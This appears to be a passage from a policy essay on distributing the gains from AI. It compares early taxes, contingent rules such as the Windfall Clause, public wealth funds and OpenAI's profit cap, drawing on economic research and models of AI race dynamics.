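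Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers provided generous public services to buy support because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Such a threat can therefore be enough on its own to make rulers invest in people. Drago and Laine doubt that it will be enough under AI. Rulers who make concessions to avoid a revolt can withdraw them later, and AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolts much easier to detect and defeat. Drago and Laine also expect AI to weaken the incentives to invest in people more than oil does, because oil still requires some workers and eventually runs out.

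The resource curse is an observed tendency, but its extension to AI is a forecast, and Drago and Laine suggest a way to tell whether it is coming true. They expect the curse to be taking hold when AI-related revenue makes up about as much of government revenue as oil does in Norway (about 30 percent) or Saudi Arabia (75 percent). In the average rich country, all corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent in 2022. But Norway shares its oil wealth widely, so this measure shows how much a state depends on one source of income, not whether it neglects its people.

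Drago and Laine want governments to prepare a sovereign wealth fund with stakes in highly automated companies and a duty to pay citizens a set percentage. They also suggest constitutional requirements to meet basic needs. But they do not expect institutions alone to withstand the change in incentives. Much of their programme aims to keep people economically useful for longer, through AI tools that assist workers instead of replacing them. The extra time would let more people acquire businesses, data and AI systems of their own, and would let voters respond. Voters would lack that time if they recognised full automation and then lost their jobs within a single election cycle.

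### How wealth positions could become permanent

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) argues that people without capital could no longer grow rich by their own talent after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at most kinds of work. If they still could, political influence might matter less. A modified version of the essay became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, so the two works are not independent support for the argument.

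At present, money often fails to buy the best talent. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had far more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX overtook it. Once AI can replace human talent, anyone with enough computing hardware can run copies of the best AI researcher, and an investment fund can launch hundreds of start-ups without looking for founders. Newcomers then have little to offer that owners of capital cannot buy. L Rudolf L also cites *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes past large reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. L Rudolf L therefore predicts that people who hold significant capital when AI replaces human talent will keep their lead permanently.

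The main fear here is that nearly everyone would depend on the goodwill of states or AI owners, and L Rudolf L wants people to secure that goodwill "while we have leverage". Extreme poverty is a lesser fear. L Rudolf L calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, 1 percent of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000.

Trammell and Patel go further in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, arguing that the gap between rich and poor would keep widening. Their conclusion depends on five premises, and present data directly support only two of them.

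| Premise | Kind of claim | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can replace workers across the economy | Forecast | Expected progress in AI and robotics |
| Rich people save more of their income | Observed so far, forecast for an automated economy | Studies of household saving |
| Rich people earn higher returns | Observed so far, forecast for an automated economy | The largest US university endowments earned the highest returns from 1980 to 2010 |
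| No war, reckless heir or other shock breaks up the largest fortunes | Forecast | Tighter family trusts and possibly a more stable world |
| Governments do not redistribute heavily | Assumption about policy | The outcome that a new tax would try to prevent |

If everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would be extreme but stable. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini coefficient of about 0.95, compared with the national record of 0.63, set by South Africa in 2014. With unequal saving and returns, the gap has no natural limit. Suppose one family has $100 million, another has $1 million, and neither earns wages. The richer family earns a 20 percent annual return and reinvests nine-tenths of it, so its wealth grows by 18 percent a year. The other earns 15 percent and reinvests half, so its wealth grows by 7.5 percent a year. After 30 years,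 the first family is about 1,640 times as rich as the second, up from 100 times at the start.

Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital, with rates that rise steeply with wealth. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. People tend to care less about money they leave behind than about money they will spend, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving by less than a tax on living owners would. They concede that a capital tax would still slow growth, and more than it does today, because saving would drive growth in an automated economy. In a note added in January 2026, they accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would avoid this slowdown, but they expect ownership to become concentrated anyway.

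This essay supports early rules only indirectly. If the same families still own most of the wealth in 2060, the legislature will know whom to tax. Trammell and Patel even expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to reward hard work and voters regard inherited wealth as less deserved. Permanent concentration of wealth is therefore a reason for early rules only when combined with a claim like Sterri's that the public will lose the power to tax.

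The need for a worldwide tax is a separate reason to hurry. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to abandon bank secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to banks that would not cooperate. Trammell and Patel warn that a country that attracted most of the world's automated capital might soon outgrow all other countries combined. Other governments could not pressure it the way the United States pressured Switzerland, so an agreement might be easier to enforce before such a country emerges.

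*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to L Rudolf L on the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes the prediction that inequality will become permanent. It considers later government intervention quite likely, because voters who tolerate billionaires as a source of growth may be less patient with owners who no longer contribute anything. But one of its examples shows how valuable an early start could be. Suppose capital grows a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while someone who receives their first payment at that point has only $50,000. The growth rate is extreme, but at any high rate of return, a small grant of capital now can be worth more than a large one later.

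### Whether an early law would survive

If AI owners become powerful enough to block a sharing law after the gains arrive, they may also be powerful enough to repeal one that already exists. This is the hardest problem for supporters of early rules. A company's promise can be just as easy to undo as a law. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but Drago and Laine noted in April 2025 that it was already changing its structure to remove such limits.

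One reason to legislate early is that repealing a law is often harder than blocking one. Suppose two legislative chambers and a president must all agree to any change, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of siding with AI owners after the gains arrive. A new sharing law passes only if none of them sides with the owners, so its chance is 12.5 percent. An existing law is repealed only if all three do, so its chance of surviving is 87.5 percent. But this advantage depends on the three being independent. If AI owners win over either all of them or none, with even odds, a late law's chance of passing and an early law's chance of surviving are both 50 percent. An early law therefore adds the least protection if a small group captures the whole government, which is the case its supporters fear most.

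Opponents can also weaken a law without repealing it, for instance by adding exemptions or cutting the tax authority's budget.

The better answer is to spread ownership, so that many people have a reason and the means to defend it. Huang and Manning describe a virtuous cycle in which citizens' stakes grow with AI's share of the economy, and their economic and political influence support each other. Drago and Laine similarly want people to have "owned rather than borrowed power". A basic income also creates defenders, as state pensions have done, but a government can end it by stopping the payments, and the recipients then lose the money they would need to fight back. To take away shares, a government has to seize property, which large investors may also oppose because their own shares could be seized too.

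This protection depends on how much people own. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest tenth of American households own 93 percent of household-held public shares, and the bottom half own 1 percent. A token stake would not change that balance. A fund of public shares could also miss much of the gain, because the fastest-growing firms often remain private. Owners can also lose wealth without open seizure. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a question on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which some nobles make the kingdom's laws and finances so complex that the others lose their property through due process. Small shareholders could face similar losses if companies diluted their shares or moved profits into subsidiaries they did not own. Legal title also offers little protection against a government that controls an automated army and ignores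 its courts.

Supporters of early ownership also have to win the transfer now, against owners who are already rich and organised. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* is pessimistic about their chances, because the US senator Elizabeth Warren and the economist Thomas Piketty have campaigned hard for wealth taxes and lost. It suggests leaving the tax to a later democratic government and working now to make sure democratic government survives. For example, the White House could ask AI companies to design their models to obey the government over the company when the two conflict.

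## The case for waiting until the gains are visible

A later government could also design a better tax. It would know who had made money from AI, would be less likely to tax investment that AI still needed, and might have to take only a small share of a much larger economy. But waiting helps only if the country is still willing to share by then, so people who favor waiting need reasons to expect that it will be.

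### Nobody knows who will receive the gains

Suppose AI services are worth $1,000 billion a year to the businesses and households that use them, and cost developers $100 billion to provide. A developer with a monopoly might charge $600 billion and make $500 billion in profit, so a 20 percent tax on developers' profits would raise $100 billion. If several developers compete and push the price down to $105 billion, they make $5 billion between them and the tax raises only $1 billion. Users keep gains worth $895 billion, which the tax does not cover. If chips were scarce, chip makers could raise their prices and take much of the money instead, as could landowners if few sites were suitable for data centres.

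Nayebi (2025) writes in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* that the possible outcomes include lower prices, concentrated profit and profit moved offshore, and warns that more competition between AI firms can leave less profit to tax. Forecasts are unlikely to settle which to expect. The economist Alex Imas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that his profession has been "famously terrible at forecasting", and that economists' predictions about the labour market vary widely.

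A tax based on a mistaken forecast can do harm as well as raise too little money. Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell extend a standard model of automation to compare AI taxes in two worlds, one where AI mostly replaces workers and one where it mostly makes them more productive. According to TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026), a fixed tax designed for either world causes large losses of welfare in the other.

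A tax on AI also needs a legal definition of AI. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, asks whether a tax on computing should cover a chip that renders a video game or a phone that corrects spelling. If the definition is narrow, firms will relabel their computing to avoid the tax, and if it is broad, the government ends up taxing everything with a processor.

Programmes that spend the money have a similar problem. The United States used to run Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, but few eligible workers claimed it. Bunn and Muresiano think this was mainly because it was hard to show that trade had caused a particular layoff. They expect the same problem with AI and would rather improve unemployment insurance, which pays laid-off workers regardless of what caused the layoff.

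In the meantime, existing taxes still apply to the gains. Bunn and Muresiano point out that investors who sell AI shares at a profit may owe capital gains tax. Data centres pay property tax, which helped Loudoun County in Virginia lower residents' tax burdens in 2025.

Uncertainty about who will gain is a good reason not to tax one group of likely winners, but some early laws can work without anyone knowing who the winners will be. A tax on all household spending collects from developers, chip makers and landowners when they spend their gains. A public fund can buy shares in every listed company. The fund would miss gains that reached users as lower prices, but those are already spread fairly widely, at least among people who still have money to spend.

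Choi and Connell instead propose a sales tax on AI use that rises when real wages fall and turns into a subsidy when real wages rise. An independent body would set the rate. In their comparison, this was the only policy that improved welfare in both worlds. A government could use the rule to see when workers are losing out, but not which companies or landowners are receiving the money.

Waiting for better information can also take too long. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) note in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that when Chinese imports displaced American factory workers in the 2000s, much of the policy discussion came only after many of the economic and social consequences had become entrenched. The argument for waiting for better information is therefore strong against a special tax on AI developers, but much weaker against early laws that apply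 to the whole economy.

### Taxing investment too soon

AI hardware has to earn a lot to be worth buying because it goes out of date quickly. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, an earlier essay by Albrecht, suggests that cutting-edge hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value in a year. If investors also want a 3 percent return, a $100 chip has to earn $33 in its first year. A 10 percent tax on those earnings would leave the investor with $29.70, which does not cover the chip's $30 loss of value. Firms would then buy only those chips they expected to earn about $36.70 or more.

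The same essay argues that workers would bear much of the cost of a capital tax. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they invest less when the tax is imposed. Machines become scarcer, and the return before tax rises until savers again earn the after-tax return they require. The owners of the remaining machines are then no worse off, but workers have less equipment and earn lower wages. Firms cut back on machines even more if they can easily replace them with workers. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but people could still spend their money instead of investing it.

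An early tax does this damage for longer. If AI capital grows by 20 percent a year, it is about 6.2 times as large after ten years. If a tax slows growth to 18 percent, the capital is about 5.2 times as large, which leaves the government with about 15 percent less to tax from then on.

However, delay avoids discouraging investment only if investors do not expect the tax. A company that builds a data centre in 2027 will consider the taxes it expects to pay in 2035. If it thinks a future government might impose a very high tax in a crisis, it may invest less than it would under a modest tax that was already law.

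The damage also depends on what a government taxes. A consumption tax leaves the reward for saving intact, and a fund that buys shares at market prices does not reduce what investors earn. Under transformative AI, wages would be a small part of income, so the effect on wages would matter less, but a tax on capital would still slow growth.

Some people would welcome slower investment. Albrecht quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who considers a compute tax a sensible way to slow automation. That is a reason to tax early, but it has little to do with raising money, and Albrecht also cites Korinek's view that a compute tax would not raise much. For anyone who wants to share large gains, the investment argument is a good reason not to tax chips, data centres or business use of AI while firms are still building capacity.

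### Whether growth would make higher taxes unnecessary

In Marginal Revolution's *A final remark on AGI and taxation* (January 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who are confident that AGI is coming should call for tax cuts now, while everyone else can "wait and see". He reasons that the United States has so much public debt that, without AGI, it would need to raise taxes even after significant spending cuts. Any meaningful version of AGI would remove that need by producing far more goods and services. The Cato Institute (2026) similarly argues that it matters less who is getting richer faster if everyone is getting richer.

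Growth also makes a fixed payment easier to afford. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion. $5 trillion is about 17 percent of output in an economy that produces $30 trillion a year. After ten years of 10 percent growth, output would be about $78 trillion, and the same payments would equal 6.4 percent of it.

That calculation assumes the payment stays at $15,000 while average income grows 2.6 times. Growiec and colleagues suggest that governments consider linking a basic income to output or capital, so that it rises with the economy. The payments would then cost 17 percent of output however rich the country became. Growth reduces the tax rate needed to keep people out of poverty, but not the rate needed to give them a constant share of the gains.

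Budget estimates support Cowen on the direction of the effect but suggest that moderate growth would not be enough. The Yale Budget Lab modelled five years of productivity growth at 2.5 percent, up from 1.8 percent over the past decade, and found that the deficit would shrink if employment stayed full (Axios, *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, 2026). According to Reason (2026), one additional percentage point of growth a year would bring in $834 billion more revenue in 2036, about a fifth of that year's projected deficit.

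The fiscal gains from higher productivity could also be smaller if AI were the source. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) estimates that an exceptional rise in productivity could cut the deficit by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036, but effects specific to AI, such as longer lifespans, could reverse more than half of that. According to Fortune (2026), the Yale researchers warn that income may shift from labour to capital, which governments generally tax more lightly. Faster growth also tends to raise interest rates, which increases the cost of public debt.

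Dynan and colleagues show that the effect of faster productivity growth on US federal debt depends heavily on who receives the extra income. They start from official projections in which the debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent thirty years later. The table shows how much lower the final figure would be if productivity grew faster.

| Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Reduction in debt after 30 years, as a share of GDP |
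|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 39 points |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 49 points |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from capital only | 49 points |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 94 points |

In the last two rows, the economy is about 35 percent larger after 30 years than it would have been without the extra growth. If all the extra income goes to capital, the government collects so little of it that debt falls no further than it does with half the growth. Dynan and colleagues assume an average tax rate of 15 percent on this capital income, compared with 25.9 percent on all income of the richest fifth. Existing taxes would therefore collect some of the gains, as Bunn and Muresiano expect, but perhaps much less than they collect from ordinary growth.

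In the first row, 30 points of the 39-point reduction come from public spending that grows more slowly than GDP, and only 2 come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Pensions that people already receive, for example, rise with prices but not with wages. The budget improves largely because retirees and public services get a smaller share of the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that this would last, because Congress has usually kept many kinds of spending roughly stable relative to GDP.

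These estimates assume much slower growth than Cowen's argument allows for, so they do not refute it. If output grew by 10 percent a year, even a low tax could pay for a great deal, provided that the owners of capital paid it. But tax cuts now would be as much a gamble on a forecast as an early AI tax. If AGI did not arrive, the government would have even more debt to repay.

### Why rich countries might go on sharing

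Waiting is safe only if a later government can still tax AI owners. Trammell and Ho point to today's support for elderly people and explain how such transfers could continue even if nearly everyone's labour lost its value. In their account, when one rich citizen evades tax, the others' taxes fund a legal system that makes him pay. The others keep paying because the same would happen to them if they stopped.

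Suppose 100 owners each owe $1 million a year in tax, and courts funded by these taxes impose a $2 million fine on anyone who refuses to pay. An owner who refuses alone loses money, so the arrangement can last even if none of the owners cares about the people who receive the payments or needs their work. But if 60 owners refuse together, the courts lose most of their funding and may be unable to fine anyone. The owners could also legally lobby together for a lower tax.

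Trammell and Ho see this weakness most clearly in an imagined version without taxes, where robot owners cooperate only with other owners who give money to the public. A shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end the giving, and they know of nobody who proposes to rely on it. A tax system is more secure because laws and courts enforce it. But a few AI owners could agree on a plan much more easily than millions of ordinary taxpayers, so the tax system may be least secure when ownership is most concentrated.

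If richer democracies choose to spend more on welfare, an idea Sterri attributes to Pinker, people have another reason to wait. In Sterri's account, existing social insurance would prove inadequate as unemployment grew, and politicians would look for new ways to tax wealth. They might act out of duty or because voters forced them to.

The American record offers mixed support for waiting. Dynan and colleagues note that Congress has expanded public health insurance and tax credits for people on low incomes. But it also passed large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025, and large benefit cuts in 2025. Median income after inflation is more than 50 percent higher than half a century ago, yet there is still little public support for higher taxes.

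People who fear the transition paradox doubt that voters would keep their influence. Leicht's *AI & Jobs* describes a view of rights as a "thin veneer" over the power to strike or revolt. If that view is right, today's support for the elderly may depend on voters who still work and expect to grow old. The stability argument is more convincing for a wait of a few years, while most voters still have jobs, than for one that lasts until almost nobody does.

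### What a late government could still do

A government that loses wage tax revenue can borrow to cover the shortfall, as governments regularly do in recessions and many did during the Covid pandemic. A government that waited to legislate might therefore have several years to move its taxes from wages to consumption, land, inheritance or profits above the normal return.

The government would also have harsher and faster options. It could cap interest rates and stop savers from moving their money abroad, as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China did to help finance their industrialisation. If savers earn 2 percent while prices rise by 5 percent, the real value of government debt falls by about 3 percent a year at their expense. The government could also print money, default on some of its debt or seize part of people's wealth in a one-time levy, as Italy did in 1992 when it took 0.6 percent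 of bank deposits overnight.

These options make a government that acts late less likely to run out of money, but they are poor substitutes for a sharing law. Inflation and interest caps fall on people who hold cash and bonds, while AI owners are more likely to hold shares. The better taxes take longer to set up, so an unprepared government may have to use the worse ones.

### Waiting to tax without waiting to prepare

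The arguments for delay apply mainly to collecting money, and are much weaker as reasons to put off building the tax systems, ownership records and public funds a government would need to collect it.

Suppose two countries wait until 2035 to introduce a tax that would raise $500 billion a year. One has spent $5 billion preparing its tax authority and can start collecting at once, while the other needs four years to set up a system. The unprepared country loses $2 trillion in revenue. If the gains never appear, the prepared country has wasted at most $5 billion, and it may still use the system for other taxes.

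Nayebi's model gives another reason to prepare. Nayebi estimates how productive AI must become, at the tasks it can automate, to pay for a transfer worth 11 percent of GDP. AI must be about 5.6 times as productive as today's automation if the public collects about 15 percent of the income from AI capital, but only 3.2 times as productive if the public collects 33 percent. Nayebi presents this as a stress test rather than a forecast, but it suggests that collecting a larger share can substitute for a good deal of technical progress. Nayebi's measures for doing so include better reporting by companies, rules against tax avoidance and public ownership of assets.

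Dynan and colleagues suggest starting some programmes small, such as modernised help for displaced workers and a sovereign wealth fund with modest shareholdings. A government could then expand them faster than it could create new ones. The fund might lose money, especially if the government borrowed to buy the shares, but small purchases would keep the losses small. Dynan and colleagues see a greater danger in waiting for proof that the gains are going mainly to rich owners of capital, because by then those owners might be powerful enough to block some policies.

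In July 2026, Elmendorf told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on federal taxes and spending.

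## The case for rules that take effect only if the gains arrive

Lawmakers could also pass a contingent rule, which sets the terms now but collects nothing until the gains appear. It would bind AI owners while the public still has influence over them, and it would cost little if the gains turned out to be small.

The best time to agree on such a rule may be before anyone knows which company will win. Suppose ten companies each have a one-in-ten chance of earning $1,000 billion, and a rule would take $200 billion from whichever succeeds. The rule would cost each company $20 billion on average, which it may accept in return for public goodwill. Once one company has won, it would owe the full $200 billion and have far more reason to resist.

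Contingent rules have a political weakness, though. They pay nobody for years, so few people would have a reason to defend them when the threshold came near. In the earlier comparison of early and late laws, the early rule was worth $60 billion a year, or $50 billion after subtracting the damage it might do. A contingent rule could avoid that damage, but if its chance of surviving fell from 60 percent to 50 percent, it would also be worth $50 billion a year.

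### The terms of the Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues define windfall profits relative to gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Their indicative threshold is an annual pre-tax profit of 1 percent of that total, and they found no company in history that had earned so much. Apple earned about 0.06 percent in 2018. Because the threshold rises with world output, economic growth alone does not make it easier to reach, as it would with a fixed dollar amount.

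Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. The table applies it to a company that earns $2 trillion in a year, or 2 percent of a $100 trillion gross world product.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Company's profit in the bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $100 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $900 billion | $9 billion |
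| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,000 billion | $200 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

A company with $2 trillion in annual profit would owe $209 billion, about 10 percent. The money would go to organisations that spend it to benefit humanity as a whole.

The 1 percent bracket raises little money, but a company that has already made small payments would find it harder to claim later that it never meant to be bound. The organisations that receive the money would also have time to learn how to spend it while the sums were small.

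Because the threshold applies to each company separately, the clause could miss gains spread across several companies. A single company with profits equal to 10 percent of gross world product would owe 1.8 percent of gross world product. Twenty companies with profits of 0.5 percent each would earn the same total but together owe less than 0.1 percent.

### Why a company might sign

A distant and unlikely payment is cheap to promise. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. It would then owe about $488 billion a year, but they put the present cost of the promise at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Their estimate reduces the cost by 10 percent for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1 for each year, the more usual method, gives about $1.1 billion.

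The cost rises steeply as the company's prospects improve. With a 20 percent chance of the same profits and a first payment ten years away, the promise would cost about $414 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the project urgent because a company that expects the windfall is much less likely to sign.

In return for signing, a company might attract customers and employees who want AI to benefit everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than companies with a poor one. Signing might also make governments less likely to seize the company or tax it very heavily. These benefits could begin immediately, while the payments would come much later, if ever.

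Fear of criticism and nationalisation has led at least one company to offer part of a windfall to a government. Union Minière, a mining company, made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Since the company made its offer after earning the money, the episode supports the claim about companies' motives more than the claim about timing.

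Investors may prefer a company that hasn't promised to share its windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the windfall in shares, so that a signatory could still raise money by offering new investors shares with a prior claim on its profits. They also argue that the clause would barely weaken the incentive to innovate, because it applies only to profits that a company is very unlikely to earn.

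However, a small chance of enormous profits can account for most of a company's expected profit. If a company has a 1 percent chance of earning $5,000 billion a year and a 99 percent chance of earning $10 billion, about 83 percent of its expected profit comes from the unlikely case. The illustrative schedule would take about 8 percent of its total expected profit, which investors would notice, though many might accept it.

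### Whether directors may promise so much

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to act in the company's interest. Delaware courts usually defer to directors' decisions about charitable gifts, provided the gifts are reasonable. They use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving as a guide, which O'Keefe and colleagues put at 10 percent of taxable income. But under the illustrative schedule, a company with profits equal to 5 percent of gross world product would owe about 16 percent of those profits.

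O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, soon after investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been absurd pay for the head of a $100 million company, but they were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

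A shareholder might still sue to stop the payments once they became large. O'Keefe and colleagues expect such a suit to fail, because courts rarely cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party, such as a charity that has relied on the promise. They acknowledge that a court might depart from precedent because the contract is so unusual.

This defence is strongest for a company that signs early. If a windfall is already likely when the company signs, the expected cost is large, and directors would struggle to show that the goodwill was worth that much.

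### A model of companies racing to build AI

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines another reason for companies to sign such a clause. If every company expects a share of the benefits whoever wins the AI race, none has to cut corners on safety to win. The paper's game model extends earlier work on such races by Armstrong and colleagues.

Each company has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a company minds a rival's victory. When *e* is 0, losing is as good as winning, and when it is 1, losing is as bad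 as a disaster.

When the companies know one another's capabilities, the leader's best choice of safety is

lead ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

where the lead is the gap in capability between the two strongest companies. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. A larger lead would leave more room for caution.

Under a Windfall Clause, the company that wins the AI race gives a fixed share of the prize to good causes. Companies value a donated dollar less than one they keep, but they value the donation equally whether they win or lose. If they pledge the whole prize, winning brings no advantage, so nobody gains by neglecting safety.

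In a modelled race between two companies whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2, with enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster without a clause is about 23 percent and each company's expected payoff is 0.58. If both value donated money at 70 percent of money they keep, and pledge the whole prize before they know who is ahead, the chance of disaster falls to zero and each company's expected payoff rises to 0.70. Bova and colleagues also found that signing usually becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous, for example because more companies join it.

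The result depends on very large pledges. The company in the bracket example gives away about 10 percent of its profits. In this model, a pledge of that size lowers the chance of disaster only from 23 percent to about 21 percent.

Bova and colleagues also compare signing a clause before and after the companies learn who is ahead. A clause signed afterward can fit the actual race. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, a pledge of 68 percent is enough to make full safety worthwhile for it, and raises its own payoff from 0.40 to about 0.80. They conclude that late clauses are often easier to agree on, and that companies that signed early would have little reason to leave.

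The second conclusion looks too optimistic for the two-company example. A leader that has pledged everything gets 0.70. Without the clause, it would get its safety level, which is above 0.70 whenever its lead is above 0.35. With randomly drawn capabilities, that happens about 68 percent of the time. Both companies gain by signing before they know their positions, but the leader will usually want to leave the contract once it knows it is ahead. The model therefore gives a good reason to sign early, provided the contract is hard to escape.

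Bova and colleagues also do not model whether the winner would pay, though they note the concern that a company with a windfall might gain enough power to disrupt legal proceedings. They assume that only one company wins, that a disaster harms every company equally, and that no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one refusal would stop it.

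### A tax that stays dormant until a threshold

A legislature could impose similar terms on every company, including those that would never volunteer. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall but think a contract is easier to achieve, because it needs the consent of individual companies rather than a political majority. They would also let a company's obligations lapse if a well-designed tax replaced them.

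The statute for a dormant tax must specify a measure, a threshold and a rate. Suppose a law adds nothing to the tax on capital income while the labour share is 45 percent or higher, and adds one percentage point for each point the share falls below that. If the labour share falls to 35 percent, capital receives 65 percent of national income, and the extra tax of 10 percent raises 6.5 percent of national income. If the labour share falls to 20 percent, an extra tax of 25 percent on the remaining 80 percent raises 20 percent of national income. Revenue grows as the labour share falls, without a new vote.

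How the law can go wrong depends on which measure triggers the tax. A trigger based on labour's share of income could start the tax because unions had weakened or factories had moved abroad, even if AI had contributed little. A trigger based on profits could fail to start it because competition had passed the gains to users or spread them among many companies. A law could require both conditions, but the tax would then fail to start in more of the cases where people needed help.

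A sharp threshold would also be easy to game. Suppose a law takes 20 percent of a company's entire profits once they reach $500 billion. A company that earns $499 billion keeps all of it, while one that earns $510 billion keeps only $408 billion. The second company would do better to spend $11 billion on buildings it didn't need, which would bring its profits below the threshold. If the tax applied only to profits above $500 billion, the second company would owe $2 billion and would still gain by earning more. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend this kind of gradual increase for the Windfall Clause.

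They also suggest ways to stop companies from moving profits out of reach. A contract or law can count the profits of all subsidiaries together, wherever they arise. If a company sells its AI systems to an outsider, the contract or law can count the sale price as profit, so the company gains from selling only if the buyer pays more than the systems were worth to the company.

Splitting the company into separately owned businesses would be harder to prevent. Under the illustrative brackets, two businesses that each earned 1 percent of gross world product would together owe $18 billion, compared with $209 billion for the original company. The rule would have to bind both successors and apply the brackets to their combined profits.

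One company could change a national labour share only slightly, but many owners together might change it more. If owners in a $30 trillion economy relabelled $500 billion of profit as salaries, the measured labour share would rise by about 1.7 percentage points, which would cut the tax rate in the example above by the same amount. A government could limit this by excluding large shareholders' pay from the measure.

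The greatest danger to a dormant tax may be the legislature, which can raise the threshold or postpone the tax just as the first payment approaches. A private contract offers some protection because the company usually cannot change it alone.

### Public stakes as insurance

A government that owns AI shares needs no trigger, because the shares become more valuable as the companies prosper. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI disappoints and a stake is worth 50, and a 20% chance that AI transforms the economy and the stake is worth 300. The stake's average value is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 300 = 100, so a government that pays 100 for it makes no profit on average. But the stake can still be worth buying because it is worth the most if AI transforms the economy.

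| | AI disappoints | AI transforms the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from taxes on work | 400 | 150 |
| Gain or loss on the stake | −50 | +200 |
| Total | 350 | 350 |

With the stake, the government has 350 either way. Without it, the government's revenue also averages 350, but it falls to 150 when people are most likely to need help. If the price rose to 110, the government would lose 10 on average, much as a household expects to lose money on fire insurance. Stakes can therefore be worthwhile even if investors have already priced AI correctly.

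The protection depends on the size of the purchase. A stake that cost 5 would gain only 10 when the government lost 250 in tax revenue. Companies could also resist large purchases of their voting shares. O’Keefe and colleagues note that companies often have defences that take effect when an outsider acquires as little as 10 or 15 percent of their shares.

This insurance value is one of the main reasons Korinek and Lockwood call wealth funds, windfall clauses and universal basic capital preparatory. Nobody knows when AI will transform the economy or by how much, but returns on shares adjust to the outcome without a new law. The shares would pay most when wage taxes were failing, and buying them does not discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood also think funds built up early could become the institutions through which people share the output of more autonomous AI systems.

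OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. Unlike a Windfall Clause, a fund that buys shares needs money from the start. A warrant, a right to receive or buy shares on set terms, can delay the transfer of shares until a company's value passes a stated level. OpenAI's charitable parent now holds such a warrant in place of a much broader claim on the company's profits.

### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

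O'Keefe and colleagues, whose research OpenAI helped to fund, cited OpenAI's limit on investors' returns as a precedent for their clause. OpenAI (2019) announced the limit when it created a company, controlled by its nonprofit, that could raise money from investors. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their original investment, and any returns above an investor's cap would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it was committed "legally and personally" to its mission but might update the structure as the world changed.

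Later investors negotiated their own caps. Fortune (2019) reported that these would differ from the first and that Microsoft was not part of the initial round. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". A lower cap would have left more for the nonprofit, though OpenAI reportedly changed the rules in 2023 so that caps would rise over time.

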